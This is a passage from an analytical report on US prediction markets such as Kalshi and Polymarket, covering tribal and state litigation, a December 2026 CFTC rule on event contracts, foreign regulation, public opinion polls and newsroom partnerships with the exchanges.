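In September the Ninth Circuit ruled for two California tribes, the Blue Lake Rancheria and the Chicken Ranch Rancheria. According to Sieroty, the court found the tribes likely to succeed in their claim that Kalshi's sports contracts on tribal land violate the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act, the 1988 law on tribal casinos. The judges treated the contracts as Class III gaming, the category that includes casino games.

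Kalshi had argued against Nevada that federal law displaces state law, but it could not use that argument against the tribes because the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act is itself federal. It had to show instead that other acts of Congress excused it, and it relied partly on the exemption for exchanges in the federal law against internet gambling. A brief by several states, published by the Nebraska Attorney General, argued that this exemption doesn't cancel the separate prohibition on tribal land, and the court agreed. The tribes might therefore keep some protection even if the Supreme Court rules against the states, although a decision that sports contracts are swaps would weaken their case too.

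### The rule of December 4, 2026

In June 2026, the CFTC proposed replacing Rule 40.11, after an earlier request for comments drew about 3,500 responses. The new rule would follow the statute's wording, under which the agency "may" ban a gaming contract after examining it. According to Lofchie's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts*, whether a contract involves gaming would depend on what determines its payout. In 2012 and 2023, the agency had instead treated buying the contract as the gambling.

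Under the proposal, the CFTC would consider whether a contract's price gives useful information, whether people could easily manipulate it, and whether the exchange could police it. The commissioners approved the final rule on December 4, and Sieroty's report describes how it treats different subjects:

| Subject | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Overall results of professional or college sports | Unlikely to be contrary to the public interest |
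| Injuries, referees' decisions, fights and single actions by particular players | Contrary to the public interest |
| Sports below college level | Contrary to the public interest |
| Slot machines, table games and other games of chance | Banned |
| Terrorism, assassination and war | Banned |

The rule treats contracts on overall results favorably, especially when the result is easy to verify and the exchange monitors trading, bans insiders and works with the sport's governing body. It mostly disfavors contracts on things that one person could easily rig, which had also worried the sports leagues. The rule therefore addresses cheating more directly than addiction or customers' losses. The CFTC's only measure on those is its retail marketing proposal of December 3, which isn't yet in force.

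The CFTC acknowledged a weakness in the June proposal. Trading in a contract can begin before the agency has reviewed it, and the agency can ask for a suspension during a review but can't require one. If it then rejects the contract, the exchange must close out customers' positions. Someone who buys a contract of doubtful legality therefore risks having the position closed out for reasons unrelated to the event.

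The final rule will take effect 60 days after its official publication, in February 2027 at the earliest. William Havemann, a Kalshi lawyer, has already written to the Ninth Circuit that the new rule makes the judges' reading of the old one moot. He asked them to delay putting their decision into effect while Kalshi appeals to the Supreme Court.

Havemann is right about Rule 40.11, since Nelson wrote that the ban would apply only until the CFTC amended it. The change also reopens the question that Lee had set aside. But it doesn't remove the court's other reason for ruling against Kalshi, that sports contracts aren't swaps. The new rule governs which event contracts the CFTC will reject, and an agency can't make something a swap by declining to ban it. The Supreme Court also decided in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes themselves, without deferring to agencies.

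The CFTC and the SEC could use the power that Porter mentioned to write a joint rule on what counts as a swap. A joint rule would help Kalshi more because Congress expressly gave the agencies that job, though a court could still find that they had stretched the definition too far.

### The Supreme Court and Congress

On September 2, five days after the Nevada ruling, New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to hear its case (NPR, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*, 2026). Two associations of gambling regulators supported the request, arguing that state law applies to a Kalshi contract in some places but not to the same contract in New Jersey (Tupikova, *Gaming Regulator Groups Urge the Supreme Court to Hear New Jersey's Kalshi*, 2026).

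Tupikova (2026), in *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, reports that Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia also urged the Court to take the case. So did the National Football League and the Cabazon Band, the California tribe whose 1987 Supreme Court victory led Congress to pass the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act. Kalshi's petition in the Nevada case was still to come in early December. The Court often takes cases in which appeals courts disagree about a federal law, and here both the losing state and the losing company want it to rule.

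A ruling for Kalshi would let it offer sports contracts in every state under one set of federal rules, apart from any limits on tribal land. A ruling for the states would probably force it to get gambling licenses or use location checks, as Nevada's sportsbooks already do, to block customers in those states. Kalshi has objected that CFTC rules require it to give everyone impartial access, but Nelson found no evidence that the agency would punish it for obeying state law.

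Congress could end the dispute without waiting for the Court. In 2010 it removed box-office receipts from the CFTC's jurisdiction with a few words, and it could do the same with sports. It could also state that exchange contracts on sports are swaps and that sportsbook bets are not, a distinction the current definition of a swap doesn't make.

### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Britain divides the contracts by subject. Its Gambling Act of 2005 counts a bet on whether almost anything will happen as betting, unless the bet is a regulated financial product. An exchange for contracts on football or elections therefore needs a gambling license, which Betfair has. The Financial Conduct Authority regulates contracts on share prices or currencies.

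Britain moved binary options from gambling regulation to financial regulation in January 2018, and the Financial Conduct Authority banned their sale to retail customers fifteen months later. Kalshi wants its contracts classed as financial products in the United States because it could then sell them more freely, but in Britain that classification can lead to a ban on selling a contract to retail customers.

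Canadian regulators have looked mainly at how a contract pays out. In 2017, most provinces banned selling individuals binary options, which are all-or-nothing financial products, if they lasted less than 30 days. In 2025, Ontario's securities regulator settled with Polymarket's operators on the basis that their contracts were binary options. Singapore instead treated Polymarket as unlicensed gambling and blocked its site around the beginning of 2025.

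### What the label means for a buyer

Whether a contract is legally a swap or a wager determines which regulator a customer can complain to and whether state gambling rules and taxes apply. The classification may also determine whether the contract is available. It doesn't determine how the customer's winnings are taxed, because the CFTC stated in its proposal that its definitions have no bearing on tax law.

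The legal label also doesn't change the contract's expected return. Interest-rate swaps, like event contracts, are zero-sum before costs, and companies use them to manage risks they already have, not to grow their savings. Congress put swaps under federal supervision after they had contributed to a financial crisis, so that supervision doesn't show that they suit ordinary savers.

Some customers may assume that the CFTC has checked a contract before it appears in an app, but in most cases the agency has simply not objected. Even formal approval would mean only that the contract complied with the law, which for a quarter of a century hasn't required a contract to be useful to the people who buy it.

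## How the public, the press and forecasters see these markets

Americans are much more likely to call event contracts gambling than investing. But many of those who call them gambling know little about them, and some pollsters describe trading as betting before they ask about it.

### How many people have used them

Estimates of how many people use prediction markets range from 2% of adults to 19% of voters. The lowest comes from Gallup (2026), which surveyed 2,201 adults by phone in June and July. After the introduction "Thinking now about gambling", interviewers asked whether people had "placed a bet on a future non-athletic event in an online prediction market" in the past 12 months. The question excludes sports, the most popular subject, and people who consider their trading investing rather than gambling might answer no.

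The American Institute for Boys and Men (2026), a research group, commissioned Ipsos to survey 2,363 adults between February 27 and March 1. Three percent had used Kalshi in the previous six months, and 1% had used Polymarket. SSRS's *How many Americans use prediction markets for sports* reports that 5% of adults trade on sports.

Polls of voters give much higher figures. In an April 2026 poll of 2,000 registered voters reported by Scripps News, 19% said they had placed a bet on a prediction market. In a February poll of 1,008 likely voters for Paradigm (2026), an investor in Kalshi, 17% said they had put money on an outcome, and another 19% said they only looked at the odds.

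The gap probably has a lot to do with how the pollsters found people. Gallup and Ipsos selected respondents at random, while the two voter polls used people who had signed up to take online surveys. Some of these volunteers answer carelessly, which inflates the count of anything rare. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey of a similar panel, 12% of those under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Paradigm's results look similarly odd, since about 36% of its voters said they used prediction markets but only 39% had seen, heard or read anything about them in the past year.

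In November 2026, the number of individual Kalshi accounts in New York City equaled about 7% of the city's adults. As a rough check, that figure is closer to the low estimates than to the high ones, though some people use only other exchanges and some of the accounts may never have been used to trade.

There is little good evidence on why people trade. Ipsos's survey included only 96 users, of whom 50% said they traded mainly for entertainment and 41% mainly to make money. With so few people, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the order could easily be the reverse. Ipsos didn't offer hedging as an answer, so any hedgers would have had to choose "something else", which 7% of users chose.

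*Plurality oppose allowing prediction markets in Canada* (Angus Reid Institute, 2026) describes users as "almost universally sports bettors", but by its own figures the share is about three-quarters. Of the 1,803 adults surveyed in May, 22% of the 235 sports bettors had used a prediction market, as had 1% of the 1,568 others. That makes about 52 users who bet on sports and 16 who don't.

### Gambling or investing

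Pollsters have asked about the nature of the contracts in several ways. The table includes a May 2026 Harris poll of 2,045 adults, reported in the National Council on Problem Gambling's *National Survey Finds Broad Public Support for Consumer Protections* (2026).

| Poll | Choice or statement | Gambling | The alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Institute for Boys and Men | "Closer to gambling or closer to investing" | 61% | 8% investing |
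| National Council on Problem Gambling | Comparable to gambling, or most similar to investing | 45% | 27% investing |
| Scripps News | "No different from gambling operations" | 65% agreed | None offered |
| Angus Reid Institute (Canada) | "Mostly a form of gambling", or a useful way to understand likely outcomes | 35% | 3% useful |

Ipsos put its question to all respondents, including the 42% who had said they had never heard of prediction markets. Those people could judge only by the name, and they rated event contracts in the same list as slot machines and sportsbooks. Angus Reid let people answer that they weren't sure, and 37% did. The low share of Canadians who called the contracts gambling therefore doesn't mean that Canadians have a higher opinion of them.

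On the Ipsos list, the share of respondents who called event contracts gambling was much closer to the share for sportsbook wagers (84%) than to those for cryptocurrency (27%) or individual stocks (5%). Men aged 18 to 24 were less sure, with 47% calling the contracts closer to gambling, 10% closer to investing and 25% a mix of both.

Polls that ask only about sports give even higher figures, and opponents of the exchanges have paid for some of them. In August 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,025 voters for the casino industry's association, and 85% called sports contracts gambling, according to Front Office Sports. In Gambling is Not Investing's *Most Americans Say Prediction Market Sports Betting Could Increase Harm* (2026), 81% of adults said that "sports betting on prediction markets" is gambling, but that wording already calls the activity betting, which makes it hard to give any other answer.

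Mueller (2026), in *Polls*, reports two polls that a coalition of exchanges commissioned. Republicans preferred federal to state oversight by 48% to 27%, and Democrats by 45% to 35%. But more than 70% of the Scripps sample said that the exchanges should follow state gambling laws. Many people seem to want the markets regulated without minding much who does it, which may explain both results. When the Ipsos survey asked about each approach separately, 59% thought it a good idea to regulate the markets like gambling and 52% thought it a good idea to regulate them like investing, so at least 11% must have said yes to both.

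### Which contracts people would allow

Angus Reid also asked which subjects exchanges should be able to offer.

| Subject | Allow | Don't allow |
|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 42% | 34% |
| Weather | 35% | 41% |
| Elections | 24% | 56% |
| Inflation, interest rates and unemployment | 22% | 54% |
| Public health | 14% | 64% |
| Casualties in a major conflict | 11% | 70% |

An economist ranking the contracts by the value of their forecasts would put them in almost the opposite order. The public seems to judge them by whether it is decent to bet on the subject, and people are used to betting on sports.

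Americans make a similar distinction. In the Scripps poll, more than 70% were concerned about platforms that let people gamble on elections or military operations, compared with 49% for sports. In an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 60% opposed betting on election results (Sataua, 2026, *Most Americans oppose election betting*). *More than half of states restrict betting on elections* (Dayak, 2026) reports that most states prohibit election bets in at least some circumstances.

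Fewer pollsters have asked whether people believe the prices. Scripps found that 56% of voters did not trust prediction markets to forecast events accurately and 44% did, with trust rising to 67% among the youngest adults. But 57% of the sample said they were not very or not at all familiar with the markets, so most respondents were judging the idea of the markets rather than their forecasting record. People may also like a company but doubt its prices. Axios' *Americans pledge trust in prediction markets and sportsbooks* (2026) reports that Polymarket ranked 45th in a poll on corporate reputations, ahead of Disney and Ford.

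### What institutions call them

The CFTC's "financial asset class" is one of several official labels for these markets. The Pew Research Center lists Radde's analysis of midterm trading under "Leisure" and then "Gambling", but also tags it "Personal Finances". It lists Dayak's article on state election laws under "Personal Finances" and "Politics & Policy". Pew describes its work as covering "gambling and the broader prediction economy", without specifying whether prediction markets are gambling.

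In a new entry in its stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, the Associated Press defines prediction markets as "online platforms where people can bet on the outcome of an event", according to PR Newswire's *AP Style Rules for Back-to-School, Football, Midterm Elections and More* (2026). The AP tells reporters to add that the industry and some regulators do not consider this gambling.

### Odds in the news

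Newsrooms that follow the stylebook may also have a commercial interest in the exchanges. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a wave of partnerships between the two since November 2025. The New Republic's *The Media’s Embrace of Prediction Markets Could Be a Devil’s Bargain* lists CNN, CNBC and Fox News as Kalshi's partners, and Dow Jones and Substack as Polymarket's. CBS also partnered with Kalshi in time for the midterms and called the company its "prediction market sponsor", according to Zhang's *CBS Touts Integration of Kalshi, Their “Prediction Market Sponsor,” Into Election Coverage* (2026).

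The deals go beyond buying data. CNN agreed to use Kalshi's prices across its programs and run a news ticker powered by Kalshi, according to Popular Information's *The casino-fication of news*. CNBC's standard disclosure, quoted in *CNN and CNBC promote gambling to make a cheap buck*, describes a relationship with Kalshi that "includes customer acquisition and a minority investment". Unlike a newspaper that prints a poll, CNBC can therefore gain when its audience takes part by opening accounts, and also when Kalshi's value rises.

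Rupar and Legum (2026), in *How Kalshi infects the news*, counted 58 CNBC articles between December 2025 and early July 2026 that did little more than report that a Kalshi market existed. One said traders expected Spencer Pratt to advance to the runoff for mayor of Los Angeles, but he didn't. They also counted at least 22 CNBC pieces that mentioned Kalshi without disclosing CNBC's relationship with it. That is a stronger criticism than one wrong forecast, because it doesn't depend on how any event turned out.

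In TheWrap's *Inside Media's Risky Bet on Explosive Prediction Markets*, representatives of Dow Jones and CNBC defend the odds as a wisdom-of-the-crowds perspective that helps journalists cover the news. Columbia Journalism Review argues that press coverage also benefits the exchanges by lending them legitimacy while they fight in court to avoid being classed as gambling companies. Stories about politics and the economy also draw attention to the contracts that look least like sports betting. Nik Usher, a communication professor at the University of San Diego, points out that sportsbooks also signed media deals but never claimed to match the insights of an opinion poll.

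Viewers can easily confuse a price with a poll. Vincent notes in *The media needs to dig deeper into the value claims* that CNN's Harry Enten has presented Kalshi's price as the "GOP Chance to Hold the House". If a candidate polls at 52% in a two-person race and the polls' error has a standard deviation of 4 points, the candidate's chance of winning is about 69%. A viewer who reads that 69% as a share of the vote would mistake a close race for a landslide.

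Nathaniel Rakich, a former FiveThirtyEight editor, says in Columbia Journalism Review's *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (2026) that people see a 70% chance and "round that up to a hundred". He adds that the price reflects the views of people who bet on elections, who aren't a representative sample. That would be a serious flaw in a measure of public opinion, but it matters less for a forecast because unrepresentative traders have often produced accurate prices.

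Critics disagree about what newsrooms should do. The Intercept (2026) published a call for them to refuse any deal that lets them profit from an exchange's success. Tofel, in *Rules of the Road for Newsrooms Grappling With Prediction Markets*, thinks independent editing can manage the risks if the newsroom always discloses how it benefits. ProPublica has barred its journalists from trading, which is sensible because they may know news before it is published. Keys (2026), in *Researchers*, reports that university researchers warn the partnerships could further erode trust in journalism, which is plausible but is a prediction rather than a measured effect.

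### From the Policy Analysis Market to the war in Iran

A forecasting project has been canceled before because critics saw it as betting. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, where people would trade on political, economic and military developments in the Middle East. Robin Hanson helped design it. The examples on its website included the assassination of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader. On July 28, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the market as betting on terrorism. The Pentagon canceled it the next day, before it opened.

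Vincent, in *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes*, instead attributes the cancellation to the design, which he says couldn't handle the way real security events depend on one another. This is unlikely, because the market was cancelled before anyone had used it, and Hanson's method was an attempt to handle such dependence. A better alternative explanation is that the project belonged to John Poindexter's office, which was already unpopular for a plan to search Americans' personal data.

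Hanson later compared press articles about the project and found that the better-informed ones were more favorable. He was judging coverage of his own work, but later events support his finding. From 2011, a US intelligence research agency ran large forecasting tournaments with questions about wars, coups and elections. Most of the forecasters gave probabilities without staking money, and Good Judgment grew out of the winning team. The questions were as grim as some of DARPA's, yet no senator got the program canceled. Many other things had changed in the eight years between the two projects, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence about the effect of the frame.

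By 2026 people could trade on war with real money. Before the conflict in Iran, Kalshi promoted a contract on whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would be "out" as supreme leader. According to the Angus Reid Institute, the company canceled the contract and refunded its customers after an airstrike killed him, explaining that it doesn't offer markets that settle on death. In a 2026 Fortune article, social scientists describe gamblers sending death threats to a journalist who had reported on an Iranian missile attack.

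Like the senators, many Americans objected, with 59% of likely voters in a March 2026 Data for Progress poll opposed to allowing wagers on government actions such as military strikes and 28% in favor, according to FiftyPlusOne's *How Americans feel about prediction markets* (2026). The question also covered wagers on what politicians say in speeches, so the result doesn't measure opinion on military wagers alone.

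This time the objections led to a new CFTC rule banning contracts on war, but the exchanges remain open for trading on other subjects. A Pentagon official could end DARPA's project in a day with few consequences. Kalshi is harder to close because it has a license, millions of customers and investors who will pay for lawyers. Revenue from sports betting, which critics see as the industry's main vice, gives the industry the money to survive a scandal.

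Critics in 2003 also worried that terrorists would profit from their own attacks. In the 2026 case over Maduro's capture, an American soldier was accused of profiting.

### Forecasters outside the exchanges

G. Elliott Morris, who forecasts elections from polls, says it is "incredibly irresponsible" for the press to accept market odds as true probabilities. He also competes with the exchanges, and he admits that election probabilities of any kind are of limited use to readers. In May 2026 he said that his site would play down its odds, but after the midterms the site publicized how often those odds had beaten Kalshi's.

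Good Judgment has responded similarly by publishing comparisons in which its paid superforecasters beat Polymarket. The boom has given the company a famous rival to compare itself with, which may help sales, though the published scores measure only relative forecasting accuracy.

Being grouped with the exchanges could be more awkward for Metaculus, a site where people submit probabilities without staking money. Verasight's *What Americans think about prediction markets* (2026) asked 2,000 people about prediction markets and named Metaculus alongside Kalshi and Polymarket. About 45% said such markets do more harm than good, and 38% weren't sure. Metaculus may have picked up an undeserved bad reputation, but the poll can't show whether anyone trusts its forecasts less as a result.

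The small academic market at Iowa has lent credibility to the commercial exchanges. Vincent notes that these exchanges cite Iowa's record, which includes beating the polls 74% of the time in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Iowa's traders bet tiny stakes on a narrow set of contracts, so their record is weak evidence that an exchange covering thousands of subjects will be accurate.

The boom could also draw skilled people away from unpaid forecasting. A three-person team can make tens of millions of dollars a year on Kalshi, while a volunteer in a tournament might win a small prize. But much of the money on exchanges goes to people who are good at quoting prices quickly, and someone who spends a month studying a treaty may lack that skill. These arguments suggest how large the effect might be, but they don't measure it.

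Academic economists have mixed views of the markets. The Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked finance professors about forecasting and regulation. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia called prediction markets a valuable complement to economic surveys, but thought sports contracts were much closer to gambling than to useful derivatives. Stefan Nagel of Chicago thought the markets' economic forecasts were probably a little better than surveys and clearly more timely. Tobias Moskowitz of Yale preferred the exchanges to bookmakers even for sports, because he considers them more efficient and transparent.

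### Whether the label changes trust in a forecast

To test whether calling prediction markets gambling affects how much people trust their prices, a researcher would have to show people the same forecast and vary only its description. One group might read that "traders" put the chance of a recession at 70%, another that "gamblers" do, and others that the figure comes from a statistical model or a panel of experts. Polls can't answer the question by comparing people who call the markets gambling with people who trust the prices, because someone who already distrusts the exchanges may choose the word "gambling" for that reason.

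The researcher could ask for people's own estimates before and after they see the forecast, and calculate how far they move toward it:

weight = (estimate after − estimate before) / (forecast − estimate before)

Someone who raises their estimate from 50% to 60% after seeing a forecast of 70% has given the forecast a weight of 0.5. If the average weight were 0.5 with the label "traders" and 0.3 with the label "gamblers", the label would have changed how much people used the forecast. A similar test could add the words "our sponsor" to a television graphic. Using a yes-or-no question about trust instead would take about 1,600 people per version to detect a 5-point difference reliably.

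In a related test of wording, Gallup asked half of a sample whether they had "visited a casino" and the other half whether they had "gambled in person at a casino". The shares saying yes were 14% and 12%, a difference small enough to be chance. But people know whether they have been to a casino, and a label might matter more when they are judging an unfamiliar forecast.

Financial terms also don't seem to hide the risk from everyone. The Center Square's *Most Americans say prediction markets resemble gambling, poll finds* reports that 73% of adults thought terms such as "event contracts" and "swaps" made the risks harder to recognize. Yet when Ipsos asked people who had heard of prediction markets about "purchasing event contracts", 91% called it risky, slightly more than the 88% who said the same of sports bets. The first result is people's opinion about how words affect others, and neither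 pollster asked the same question in different words.

Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes ran experiments on the form of a forecast in *Projecting Confidence* (2020). People who saw a candidate's chance of winning became more certain of the result than people who saw the projected vote share. The researchers did not vary the source of the forecast, but they showed that presentation alone can change what people take from it.

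Lower trust would sometimes be reasonable. Kalshi's sports prices have been very accurate, but its political prices have been too close to 50 cents, especially months in advance. A viewer who ignores both because of the word "gambling" would be wrong to dismiss a football forecast, but may miss little by ignoring an early election price.
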